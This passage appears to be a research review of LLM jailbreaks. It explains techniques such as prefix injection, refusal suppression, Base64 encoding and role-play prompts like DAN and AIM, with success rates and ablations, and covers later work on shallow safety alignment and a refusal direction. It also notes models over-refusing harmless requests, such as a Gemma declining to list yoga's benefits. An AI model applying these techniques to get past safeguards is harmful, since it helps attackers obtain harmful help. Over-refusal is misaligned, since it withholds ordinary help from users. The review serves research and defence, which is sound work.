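| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal, compared with about 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. The experts used the same library of techniques as the random search, so knowing which ones to combine made a large difference.

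FAR.AI found these jailbreaks after release, but the techniques behind them were already public. Google and xAI, which make Gemini and Grok, could have run a similar test before launch for very little money. They may have done so and released the models anyway. A published jailbreak shows that an outsider had found a weakness by a certain date, but the developer may have known about it earlier.

The finding of zero successes against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is good evidence that copying known techniques no longer works well on the best-protected models, but it doesn't rule out rare successes. If each of the 1,500 attacks had the same independent chance of working, a success rate of 0.2% would have produced at least one success about 95% of the time. A rate of 0.1% would have produced no successes in more than a fifth of such tests, yet an attacker with an automated search could easily make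 enough attempts to benefit.

This also explains why FAR.AI found nothing on GPT-5.6 Sol a few weeks after AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. AISI's experts had inside information and could invent attacks for that system, and OpenAI had worked to block the attacks they reported. FAR.AI used methods that every developer could already have read about. It published a minimum standard for withstanding such attacks alongside its results, and stressed that meeting it doesn't make a model secure.

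FAR.AI also tests unreleased models for many developers. This work makes its researchers better qualified to run the comparison, but it also gives them working relationships with companies whose products they may be ranking.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

The Fable 5 dispute was largely about severity, for which the industry had no agreed scale. Anthropic proposed one when it announced the model's return, and said it was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Within days it released a longer draft, which *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) covered on 3 July.

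The draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have (capability gain), how many different tasks it works on (breadth), how much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, and how easily someone could learn of it. Anthropic adds the four scores to get a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as "informational", the lowest level.

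The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a real vulnerability in widely used software. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover it in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the gain would have been large. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour by the same model would score zero today.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released the first version of a similar scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. Kumari, in *Explained*, says the scale is meant to give developers a common way to measure them and identify the ones that need attention. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the four scores, each from 0 to 3.

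| Criterion | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
| Scope | Works for one action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs expert guidance throughout | A novice can run it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

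The Forum combines these into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how high or low the rating can go. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, but says ordinary policies and security ratings should handle it. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. Tom's Hardware noticed strong similarities to Anthropic's draft but couldn't confirm that Anthropic helped write the Forum's version.

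On Anthropic's account of the evidence, the Amazon bypass would score zero for capability gain on either scale. AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 would probably score high for gain and scope, but lower for discovery because they relied on privileged access. Yet the Amazon bypass drew the stronger public reaction and took a model offline worldwide, while AISI's findings appeared in one paragraph near the end of a long technical document. Part of the reason is that OpenAI had already worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI found.

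One weakness of the scales is that the companies helping to write them sell the models they will be used to rate. A developer can also lower a jailbreak's score by showing that another model already does the same thing, so as all models become more capable, the same bypass will look less serious even if it enables just as much harm. The ratings also measure danger, not originality, so a copied jailbreak could be rated critical while a new kind scores zero.

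### Why later finds dominate the record

Developers have good reason to keep early findings private, because a description of a blocked jailbreak can help an attacker find a variant that still works. OpenAI says the account of safeguards in its system card summarises a longer internal report, which included details it considered unsuitable for publication, such as information that might help attackers. The public record doesn't show how many jailbreaks the four private testing firms found in GPT-5.6.

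Anthropic's researchers did, however, describe role-play attacks on their own experimental models before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic also published many-shot jailbreaking, but its staff found it after the affected models were already on sale. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Researchers are more likely to publish general methods like these than a list of prompts that worked against one unreleased product.

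People who find jailbreaks after release may keep quiet too. Criminals have an obvious motive, and researchers who want a fault fixed don't always have anywhere to report it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by FAR.AI's leader Adam Gleave and his co-authors, says that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete reporting route. Both ran bug bounties that paid outsiders for reporting jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gleave and his co-authors complain that developers dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't promise to act at all.

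After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic also began accepting cybersecurity jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security faults. The company should receive more findings as a result, but they won't necessarily become public. Under Anthropic's draft scale, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero for discoverability, so publishing it could raise the jailbreak's severity rating. Confidentiality is sensible for security, but it leaves historians with fewer cases to study.

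The number of attempts matters as well. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new model has 100 distinct jailbreaks, and that each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding any particular one. Testers make 20,000 attempts before release, and the developer fixes whatever they find. Their chance of finding a given jailbreak is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^20,000 ≈ 18%

so they find about 18 of the 100. The public then makes a million attempts, which is enough to find practically all of the remaining 82. Most discoveries come after release, even though the testers were exactly as good as the public at each attempt.

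If a tester's attempt were ten times as likely to succeed, the same 20,000 attempts would find about 86 jailbreaks and leave 14 for the public.

| | Testers as effective as the public | Testers ten times as effective |
|---|---|---|
| Found and fixed before release | 18 | 86 |
| Found after release | 82 | 14 |
| Share found after release | 82% | 14% |
| Share of published finds that came after release, if the developer publishes none of its own | 100% | 100% |

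The last row is the same in both cases, so someone who could see only published jailbreaks could not tell whether testing before release had found a small minority of all jailbreaks or the great majority.

The number of jailbreak attempts is hard to estimate, but the public can easily make more of them than testers do. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If testers spent 5,000 hours on it and tried 20 prompts an hour, they made 100,000 attempts. Among 100 million users, the public would match that total if one in every thousand tried once.

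The public's attempts probably have less variety, though, since thousands of people pasting copies of DAN are mostly repeating one experiment. Developers can also use automated searches to make up some of the difference, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, and can continue them after launch. The example also assumes that fixing a jailbreak removes it for good. AISI expects to find similar jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which suggests that some faults survive in a slightly different form. An outsider who found one later would seem to have made a new discovery.

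The date of release can be unclear when only some customers can use a model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected organisations but not to the public. Techzine reported that OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6 in stages after seeing what had happened to Fable 5. A jailbreak that a partner finds during a limited release could be counted as found either before or after release.

The evidence suggests that most documented jailbreaks were found after release. Whether this is true of all jailbreaks is unclear, because testers could have found anywhere from a few to very many before release that were never documented. Developers could reduce this uncertainty without revealing any prompts by publishing how many distinct jailbreaks testers found before launch, how many hours they spent testing, and how many jailbreaks outsiders reported later.

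## What do competing objectives and mismatched generalization claim?

Competing objectives and mismatched generalization are two explanations of why safety training fails to stop jailbreaks. Alexander Wei and two colleagues at UC Berkeley proposed both in July 2023. Competing objectives means that a jailbreak makes a model's training to continue text and follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. Mismatched generalization means that a jailbreak uses a kind of input that the model understands but its safety training did not cover. The researchers used these ideas to build most of the 30 methods they tried on three commercial chatbots. The best attacks worked on nearly every request, but the researchers couldn't see how the companies had trained the chatbots, so the evidence for the explanations was indirect.

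### Competing objectives

Developers train a chatbot to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe. These aims don't conflict on most requests, but an attacker looks for a prompt where they do. The model then has to give either the forbidden answer or a reply that its training to predict text or follow instructions made very unlikely.

GPT-4, for example, refused to say which tools would cut down a stop sign, but it listed them when Wei and colleagues also asked it to begin its reply with an enthusiastic agreement. The researchers call this prefix injection. By their account, GPT-4 wrote the opening because asking for one is harmless in itself, and training discourages models from refusing harmless instructions. It then had to continue from that opening, and in ordinary text somebody who has just agreed enthusiastically rarely refuses in the next sentence.

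In a second technique, called refusal suppression, the user sets rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal, such as apologies and disclaimers. The model's training to follow instructions makes it less likely to start with those words, and once it has started to answer, its pretraining makes it likely to continue. A style rule, such as a ban on long words, can have a similar effect because it makes the formal refusal the model learned in training harder to produce.

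Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the goal that developers set for training. Besides the penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model, InstructGPT's goal included a reward for good replies and a term for predicting ordinary text. They give no formula for the result, but a standard one for goals of this kind shows the trade-off. If training balances the reward perfectly against the penalty, and we ignore the third term, then

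odds of refusal after training = odds of refusal before training × e^(Δ/β)

where Δ is how much more reward the model gets for refusing than for complying, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose, as an invented example, that Δ/β is 3, so training multiplies the odds by about 20. If the earlier model refused a request as often as it complied, the trained model refuses 95% of the time. Now suppose that, after an agreeing opening, the earlier model would refuse only once for every 1,000 times it complied. Training multiplies those odds by 20 as well, but the model still refuses only about 2% of the time.

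Despite the conflict, a developer could make the model safer by increasing Δ/β. At a ratio of 7, the model in this example would refuse about half the time even after the agreeing opening. But a larger reward for refusing may also make the model refuse harmless requests, and a weaker penalty lets it drift from the version that supplied its other skills.

### DAN, explained afterwards

Wei and colleagues also applied this explanation to DAN. They point out that the prompt contains dense instructions for playing the character, which rely on the model's training to follow instructions. The prompt also has the model start its reply with the character's name as a label, and pretraining makes the model more likely to continue in DAN's voice.

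This account is plausible, but it is weak evidence for the theory. The researchers already knew that DAN worked, and nearly any successful prompt contains some instruction that could be described as competing with safety training. They didn't include DAN among their 30 methods, so they didn't measure what happened without the label or with fewer instructions. They did test four similar prompts from Jailbreak Chat.

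### Mismatched generalization

According to the second explanation, mismatched generalization, safety training uses a much smaller and narrower set of examples than pretraining does. A model can therefore learn to understand kinds of input in which safety training never taught it to refuse harmful requests.

Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard code for writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A large model can learn to read it from examples in its pretraining data. Claude v1.3 refused the stop-sign question in plain English but answered it in Base64. The researchers thought that safety training had probably not included such unnatural input.

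Other disguises include ciphers, Morse code, numbers in place of similar-looking letters, and sensitive words split into pieces. Wei and colleagues also tried requests without a disguise, placing a forbidden request among several unrelated ones or asking for an article in the style of a particular website. The theory is that the model can follow all these inputs but its safety training didn't prepare it for them.

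### How separate are the two explanations?

Wei and colleagues present the two explanations separately, but some techniques fit both. They say that rules about the style of a reply exploit competing objectives, and they list requests for an unusual output format, such as JSON (a standard data format for computer programs), under mismatched generalization. One of their attacks is a style rule that asks for JSON, so it could go under either heading.

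The Base64 attack has the same ambiguity. In its full form, the user sends the request in Base64 and asks for the reply in Base64 too. Encoding the reply helps the attack, which the researchers take as a sign that the start of a reply influences whether the model refuses. They note that prefix injection exploits the same property.

In his talk *Paradigms and Robustness*, Wei (2024) traced both competing objectives and mismatched generalization to a pretraining objective that does not account for safety. He suggested having the model draft an answer, consider whether it is unsafe, and only then decide whether to send it. The model would no longer have to decode a message, follow its instructions and judge their safety all at once. By then Wei had joined the OpenAI team that built o1, a model that reasons before it replies, and he said his work on jailbreaks was part of the reason he joined.

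Later papers have sometimes changed the meaning of competing objectives. *From LLMs to MLLMs*, a survey that applies both explanations to models that accept images, keeps the original meaning, in which pretraining and instruction-following conflict with safety. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describe a conflict between being helpful and being safe, and give the example of a harmful request presented as educational. That version is easier to remember, but it leaves out the pressure to continue text naturally, which was central to the original account of the agreeing opening. It also covers almost any persuasive excuse, which makes it harder to disprove.

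### The experiment

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all released in March or April 2023. They collected the replies between 26 April and 6 May, spending no more than six days on each model to minimize interference from updates. They also set the models' randomness to its minimum.

The 30 methods included a control that sent each request unchanged and several deliberately weakened versions of other attacks. Four were popular prompts from Jailbreak Chat. Most of the rest were based on one or both explanations.

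The researchers' main test used 32 harmful requests. Half came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and the researchers adapted the other half from attacks that Anthropic's crowdworkers had written for Ganguli and colleagues. The companies had already judged these requests harmful and used such examples to guide safety training, so getting the models to answer them should have been difficult.

While developing their attacks, the researchers had tried them on the same 32 requests, so good results might have come from tuning the attacks to those requests. To check, they had GPT-4 write a larger set and kept 317 requests that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer without a jailbreak. They didn't look at this set until they had collected the replies, and they tested only the three best attacks on it.

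The researchers labelled more than 5,000 replies by hand, because many were in code or contained errors that an automatic judge might have missed. Written rules kept the labels consistent. But the researchers had also designed the attacks they were judging, and the paper reports no check by outside raters.

### What worked

The strongest method combined prefix injection, refusal suppression, Base64, style rules and a request for website content. It succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. On the 317 new requests, the figures were 93% and 87%, so tuning to the original set doesn't explain the result. When the researchers raised GPT-4's randomness and sampled five replies to each of the 32 requests, the attack still worked 84% of the time on average.

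For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 methods worked on each of the three models. The paper's claim of 100% success therefore counts a request as a success if any of 28 attempts works. Some of the 28 methods were prompts from Jailbreak Chat, so the result can't be attributed entirely to the theory.

The table shows the percentage of the 32 requests on which each Jailbreak Chat prompt succeeded. The researchers chose the top two prompts by user votes and the top two by the site's own effectiveness score, as of 13 April 2023.

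| Prompt | Rank on the site | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev Mode v2 | First by votes | 78 | 53 | 0 |
| AIM | Second by votes | 97 | 75 | 0 |
| Evil Confidant | First by score | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| Dev Mode with Rant | Second by score | 97 | 50 | 9 |

The top-scoring prompt on Jailbreak Chat never worked on GPT-4, probably because its score was based on GPT-3.5. Alex Albert, who owned the site, explains in *Report #4*, a March 2023 issue of his newsletter, that he had calculated the scores before GPT-4 came out. When he tried all of the site's roughly 70 prompts on GPT-4, only seven worked well enough for him to call them high-quality jailbreaks. Most of the others could still get swearing or mildly offensive jokes, but not instructions for building a weapon.

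Four months before the Berkeley paper appeared, Albert, one of the best-informed hobbyists, told his readers that they would now have to think carefully about the model and the assumptions behind it. He didn't say what those assumptions were.

An attack's success also depended on where the attacker could put the text. When Wei and colleagues moved Evil Confidant's instructions into GPT-4's system prompt, which an ordinary chat user couldn't edit, the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 53%.

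Claude almost always resisted these prompts, probably because Anthropic had trained it against role-play specifically. The paper cites evidence of this training, and under two of the four prompts Claude refused even the harmless request to name the mythical horse with a horn. The training didn't protect Claude from other methods. The paper's text gives a success rate of zero for all role-play attacks on Claude, but its results show that Dev Mode with Rant worked on about three of the 32 requests.

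The researchers' attacks were not always better than the public's. On GPT-4, the public jailbreak AIM succeeded on 86% of the 317 new requests, the same as the researchers' second-best combination. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, AIM succeeded on 97% of the original 32 requests, while the researchers' two strongest combinations succeeded on 3% because that model couldn't read Base64. The theory-guided attacks had their clearest advantage on Claude, where AIM never worked.

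### What the ablations show

Wei and colleagues ran ablations on three attacks, removing or changing one part at a time to see whether that part mattered. The table gives the percentage of the 32 requests on which each version succeeded.

| Version | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Agreeing opening | 22 | 0 | 28 |
| Neutral opening, a simple greeting | 6 | 0 | 3 |
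| Rules against refusing | 25 | 16 | 28 |
| The same rules, inverted to invite apologies and disclaimers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Request and reply both in Base64 | 34 | 38 | 3 |
| Only the request in Base64 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the reply in Base64 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

With a neutral opening, GPT-4 complied with 6% of requests instead of 22%. The attack therefore seems to depend on what the opening commits the model to, not just on telling it how to begin. The difference on GPT-4 is only two successes against seven, which could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the neutral opening succeeded once and the original nine times. The Claude results provide no evidence either way, since neither version worked.

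The comparison of rules gave a larger difference on GPT-4, where the rules against refusing succeeded 25% of the time and the inverted rules never did. But the inverted rules aren't neutral, because they encourage the model to apologise and so push it towards refusing. The unchanged request is a better baseline, and it succeeded only 3% of the time, so the rules against refusing still clearly helped.

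These results show that the wording mattered, but several mechanisms could have produced them. The proposed explanation is that pretraining makes a refusal unlikely after an agreeing opening. Instruction tuning could have had the same effect, because many of its example replies begin by agreeing and few of those then refuse. The opening used in the test was also gleeful and defiant, so it may have worked partly by giving the model a character to play. Researchers would have to vary the training as well as the prompt to separate these possibilities.

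The Base64 results support mismatched generalization less than the stop-sign example suggests. Encoding only the request, the simplest test of the idea, worked on about three of the 32 harmful requests for GPT-4 and none for Claude. Both models could answer the harmless question about the horned horse in Base64, so they could evidently read it. Yet GPT-4 refused 88% of the harmful requests and Claude refused 97%. Safety training seems to have extended to encoded requests most of the time, though some refusals may have come from a general tendency to refuse unusual input.

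In one reply that the paper reproduces, GPT-4 decoded a request about money laundering, wrote it out in plain English, and then refused. Safety training had covered plain-English requests of this kind. Asking for a reply in code would have discouraged GPT-4 from writing out the decoded request, which may be why encoding both the request and the reply worked so much better than encoding either alone.

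Even the published example of Claude answering a bare Base64 message was unusual. In the main test, Claude complied with only about one in 32 requests sent in Base64 with no other instructions. The evidence therefore doesn't support the idea that a model answers encoded requests with no regard for safety, though mismatched generalization can still be a weakness if it makes refusal less reliable without removing it.

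### Does combining techniques add anything?

On GPT-4, prefix injection alone worked on 22% of requests, refusal suppression on 25%, and Base64 on 34%. A single prompt that combined all three worked on 56%. If their successes were independent, an attacker who tried the three separately would have succeeded on about 62% of requests, so the combination may only have saved two attempts. The successes were probably not independent, because some requests are easier than others, and this would lower the true figure for separate attempts.

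The gain was clearer on Claude. Used separately, the three techniques succeeded 0%, 16% and 38% of the time. If their successes were independent, at least one would work about 47% of the time, but the combined prompt worked 66% of the time. Prefix injection had no success on Claude by itself. It may have helped only once another technique had weakened the refusal, or the other two techniques may have produced the whole gain. More elaborate combinations did better, reaching 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude.

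### Predictions

Wei and colleagues drew several general conclusions about future models and defences. The table restates them as claims that later research could test. The paper doesn't specify what would refute each claim, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Prediction | Grounds given in 2023 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Making models larger will not by itself remove competing objectives | The same kinds of attack worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4 | Larger models with the same kind of training stop giving way to agreeing openings |
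| New abilities will open new gaps in safety training | GPT-4 could follow Base64 and sometimes complied, while GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read it | Models refuse as reliably in a newly learned code as in plain English, with no extra training |
| Combinations of simple attacks may be the hardest to stop | The three best attacks on GPT-4 all combined techniques | Training against single techniques also stops their combinations |
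| Safeguards may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect | A filter that can't decode a message can't recognise the harm in it | A much weaker checker protects a strong model as well as an equally capable one would |

Making a model larger doesn't change what developers train it to do. If the training goal trades safety against continuing text, a larger model faces the same trade-off. This prediction about size allows for improvement from better safety training, so a safer large model would refute it only if size alone made the model safer. Wei and colleagues suggested that a full solution might mean including human values from the start of pretraining, instead of adding safety at the end.

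The example given for the second prediction was ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 misread most requests written in ROT13, but the researchers thought that GPT-5 might be able to read them, which could make the cipher a new way around safety training.

The paper's comparison of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 is only a rough test of how a model's size affects its vulnerability to jailbreaks. GPT-4 was more vulnerable to Base64 but considerably less vulnerable to the prompts from Jailbreak Chat. OpenAI had also spent six months on GPT-4's safety and reliability, according to a statement that Albert quotes. The two models differed in safety training as well as ability, so the experiment can't separate the effects of each.

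The fourth prediction, which the researchers call "safety-capability parity", applies to people as well as software. They expected human labellers to struggle with heavily disguised requests and replies, and more capable models to find subtler ways of hiding a message in ordinary text. They also expected models to help attackers. When they asked Claude to rewrite a request so that it could later reconstruct the original, it sometimes chose Base64 without being told to. Given the same task, GPT-4 once translated the request into Spanish and replaced some letters with numbers.

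### Indirect confirmation

Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they had only "indirect confirmation" of their explanations, because OpenAI and Anthropic kept the details of their models private. The explanations concern what safety training contained and how different parts of training interact, but the researchers could observe only the models' replies. They couldn't, for example, search the training data for Base64, or train one model with encoded refusals and another without. They called for open copies of safety-trained models so that others could run such experiments.

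The idea has still been influential. The organisers of NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference, chose the paper for a talk, and *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) credits the two failure modes with helping people design attacks and defences. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* is more cautious. It calls the pair "a prominent hypothesis" and says the reasons for particular failures are not understood well enough.

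The paper also acknowledges that some of its techniques were already public. Among its disguises, it credits Morse code to a Twitter post from March 2023, and the splitting of sensitive words to earlier research and a Reddit post. The instruction that led Claude to choose Base64 came from a post on LessWrong, an online forum. But the researchers don't record which ideas they reached by reasoning and which they had first seen online. They withheld the exact wording of their strongest attacks and gave OpenAI and Anthropic their preliminary results before publication.

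## Do the two explanations survive later tests?

Later experiments support both explanations of how safety training can fail, but they don't show that every jailbreak works in one of two distinct ways. In 2024 researchers left a deliberate gap in the safety training of small models, and the models failed to refuse requests that fell in the gap, as mismatched generalization predicts. Other researchers argued that making a model begin its reply by agreeing works because safety training mainly changes the first few words of a reply. This makes the idea of competing objectives more precise, but it also makes the two explanations harder to separate. Both categories are so broad that almost any jailbreak can be fitted into one of them afterwards, so the most informative tests are those where researchers changed a model's training and measured the result.

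### A toy model with a known gap

Wei and colleagues could neither see nor change how companies had trained the chatbots they attacked. Jain, Lubana and colleagues avoided this problem in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (NeurIPS 2024) by training their own models, with about three million weights each, on an artificial language.

Each input in this language consists of a string of symbols and operations to perform on it, and the correct output is the resulting string. The researchers compare an operation to a verb such as "design" and the string to its object. Neither is harmful alone, but the combination can be, as when the thing being designed is a bomb rather than a bicycle. The researchers marked some combinations as unsafe and trained the models to refuse them by answering with a blank symbol.

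The language had 12 symbols for operations. Two of them did the same thing as two others, and the researchers left these duplicates out of safety training. They imitated mismatched generalization by putting one of the duplicates into an unsafe input. They imitated competing objectives by mixing safe and unsafe elements in one input, using either two operations or two kinds of text.

The table shows how well models followed unsafe instructions after three kinds of safety training. Imitation uses only examples of good replies, preference training also shows the model worse replies to avoid, and unlearning directly penalises forbidden answers.

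| Safety training | Ordinary unsafe input | Mixed operations | Mixed text | Left-out symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 51.6% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Preference training | 11.8% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning | 5.0% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |

After imitation training, the model scored 99.8% for refusing ordinary unsafe inputs and 51.6% for following them. The same set of outputs can't produce both rates, so the reported figures are probably not ordinary success rates. The second score may measure how well the model continued a forbidden answer when given the beginning. Comparing columns is therefore more informative than reading any single figure.

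Refusal almost completely failed on the left-out symbols, even though each did the same thing as a symbol that safety training had covered. If refusal had carried over, that would have counted against mismatched generalization. A large chatbot may carry refusal over more easily, since it has learned a lot about how a code such as Base64 relates to English. GPT-4 refused most of the harmful requests that Wei and colleagues merely encoded. The toy model shows that a gap in safety training can be enough to make refusal fail, but not how often this happens in a real chatbot.

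The test of competing objectives is less convincing. It has no equivalent of a model's tendency to continue a reply that opens by agreeing. Safety training had also used only text of one kind or the other, so the mixed text was unlike anything the training had covered. The high scores for mixed text could therefore be further evidence for mismatched generalization.

Jain and colleagues also looked at the models' internal activations. For each input they calculated

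τ = distance from the average unsafe input − distance from the average safe input

An input whose activations are 5 units from the unsafe average and 2 from the safe average has a τ of 3 and looks safe. Safety training moved the activations of safe and unsafe inputs apart, and the methods that separated them more also made the models harder to jailbreak. Successful jailbreaks of both types had activations close to those of safe inputs, and the weight changes from safety training hardly affected these jailbreaks. The researchers found the same separation between plain safe and unsafe requests in two generations of Meta's Llama models.

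They then amplified the change from safety training by using the weights W + αΔW, where W is the model's weights before safety training and ΔW is the change. Setting α to 1 gives the safety-trained model, and a larger α alters the model more. Raising α above 1 made the model with imitation training more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe inputs. Its safety training had apparently produced a useful change that was too small. In their conference slides, Jain and colleagues present such a controlled setting as a way to generate plausible hypotheses, which is a fair description of what a toy language can do.

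### Safety in the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer a more detailed explanation of why an agreeing opening works. They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, and call this "shallow safety alignment".

The researchers first tested pretrained models that had received no safety training on 330 harmful requests, using GPT-4 to judge the replies. Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time. When the researchers made every reply begin with an apology and the words "I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For Google's Gemma-7B it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both pretrained models would already usually continue a refusal once it had begun, so safety training could achieve most of its effect just by making that opening more likely. The chat version of Llama-2-7B began with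 one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of cases.

To see where safety training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues compared each chatbot with its pretrained version at every position in a harmful answer. They used a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p × log(p / q)

where p is the chatbot's probability for a possible next token, q is the pretrained model's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. D is zero if the two models agree. In an invented example with only two options, refusing and complying, suppose that the pretrained model would begin with a refusal 10% of the time and the chatbot 99% of the time. D is then about 2.2. If the chances of turning back to a refusal later in the answer are 5% and 10%, D is only about 0.02.

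In the real models, D was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Some of this difference may come from instruction tuning, because the chatbots had received both kinds of training. The researchers also started the chatbots' replies with part of a harmful answer. As they made that part longer, the rate at which the chatbots continued with harmful text rose from near zero to over 50%.

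Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why safety training mostly affects the opening of a reply. First, people who write training examples rarely write a reply that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. Second, when a chatbot learns from rewards for its own replies, it soon refuses from the first word, so it gets almost no training in recovering from a harmful opening.

This account refines and connects the two explanations. As in mismatched generalization, safety training has a gap, but the gap is in the replies it covered rather than the requests. Once a reply is past its opening, the model's training to continue text determines what follows, as in competing objectives. The account also helps explain why repeating a request can work, which the two explanations largely leave out. If refusal depends on a few tokens, random sampling will occasionally produce a different opening.

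Shallowness seems to result from how developers train models, because other training can reduce it. Qi and colleagues added training examples that begin with a harmful answer and then change to a refusal, and this often made models more resistant to common attacks. If a model's tendency to continue text always prevented it from refusing after a harmful opening, this training would have failed.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result from presenting training examples in stages. The researchers measured how strongly training suppressed each token in unsafe replies. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 9.0 with the staged method and 3.3 with standard preference training. The models also became more resistant to attacks that supply the opening of a reply.

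Even a model with shallow safety training may carry information about harm much further into a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the special markers that normally introduce an assistant's turn at different points in harmful replies. The model's activations at these markers distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones, more clearly as the reply went on. The activations at the words the model had generated gave a much weaker signal. So a chatbot that keeps helping after an agreeing opening may still have information about the harm, and may just lack training that turns it into a refusal at that point.

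### Is refusal a single direction?

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the internal signal that produces a refusal. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. In each model, the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests gave them a direction in the space of possible activations.

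When the researchers erased that direction, the models answered many harmful requests they had refused before. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one version of Gemma declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous. These two interventions are stronger evidence that the direction causes refusal than a correlation between them would be.

The finding doesn't contradict either explanation. It identifies something that a jailbreak can weaken, while the explanations concern why a particular prompt would weaken it. The finding is most useful for adversarial suffixes, which neither explanation accounts for well. A meaningless string doesn't obviously set one goal against another. Mismatched generalization might apply, since safety training presumably contained no such strings, but it can't explain why a search has to reject so many nonsense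 strings before it finds one that works. Arditi and colleagues found that successful suffixes stop the refusal signal from spreading through the model, so the search has to happen on a string with that specific effect.

However, a single direction is only part of the mechanism. Arditi and colleagues tested the altered models on 159 harmful requests, with and without each model's usual system prompt.

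| Model with the refusal direction removed | Harmful answers with system prompt | Harmful answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |

Llama 2's system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, apparently restored much of the resistance that Arditi and colleagues had removed. Qwen's minimal prompt made little difference. They doubted that the wording alone explained this contrast, and thought the two model families might respond differently to system prompts in general.

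Later research also found more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those for safety and those for tasks a model can't do. Each had its own direction, although the safety-related ones were closer to one another. Strengthening any of them had much the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can control refusal. Describing refusal as a single direction is therefore a good approximation for many purposes, but it is incomplete.

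### Do different jailbreaks have the same effect inside?

If competing objectives and mismatched generalization are separate mechanisms, jailbreaks of the two types might look different inside a model. In the toy language they looked much the same, because successful attacks of both types resembled safe inputs. Chen and colleagues similarly found that many-shot prompts moved a model's activations towards those for harmless requests.

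*Minionese* summarises a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that complicates this account. They found separate directions for whether a request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal direction while the model still represented the request as harmful.

The toy model couldn't have shown this difference, because "unsafe" in its language means only "something safety training taught the model to refuse", whereas a large chatbot has been trained on a lot of text about harm before safety training begins. The many-shot result is harder to reconcile, but Chen and colleagues may have been measuring mostly the refusal signal.

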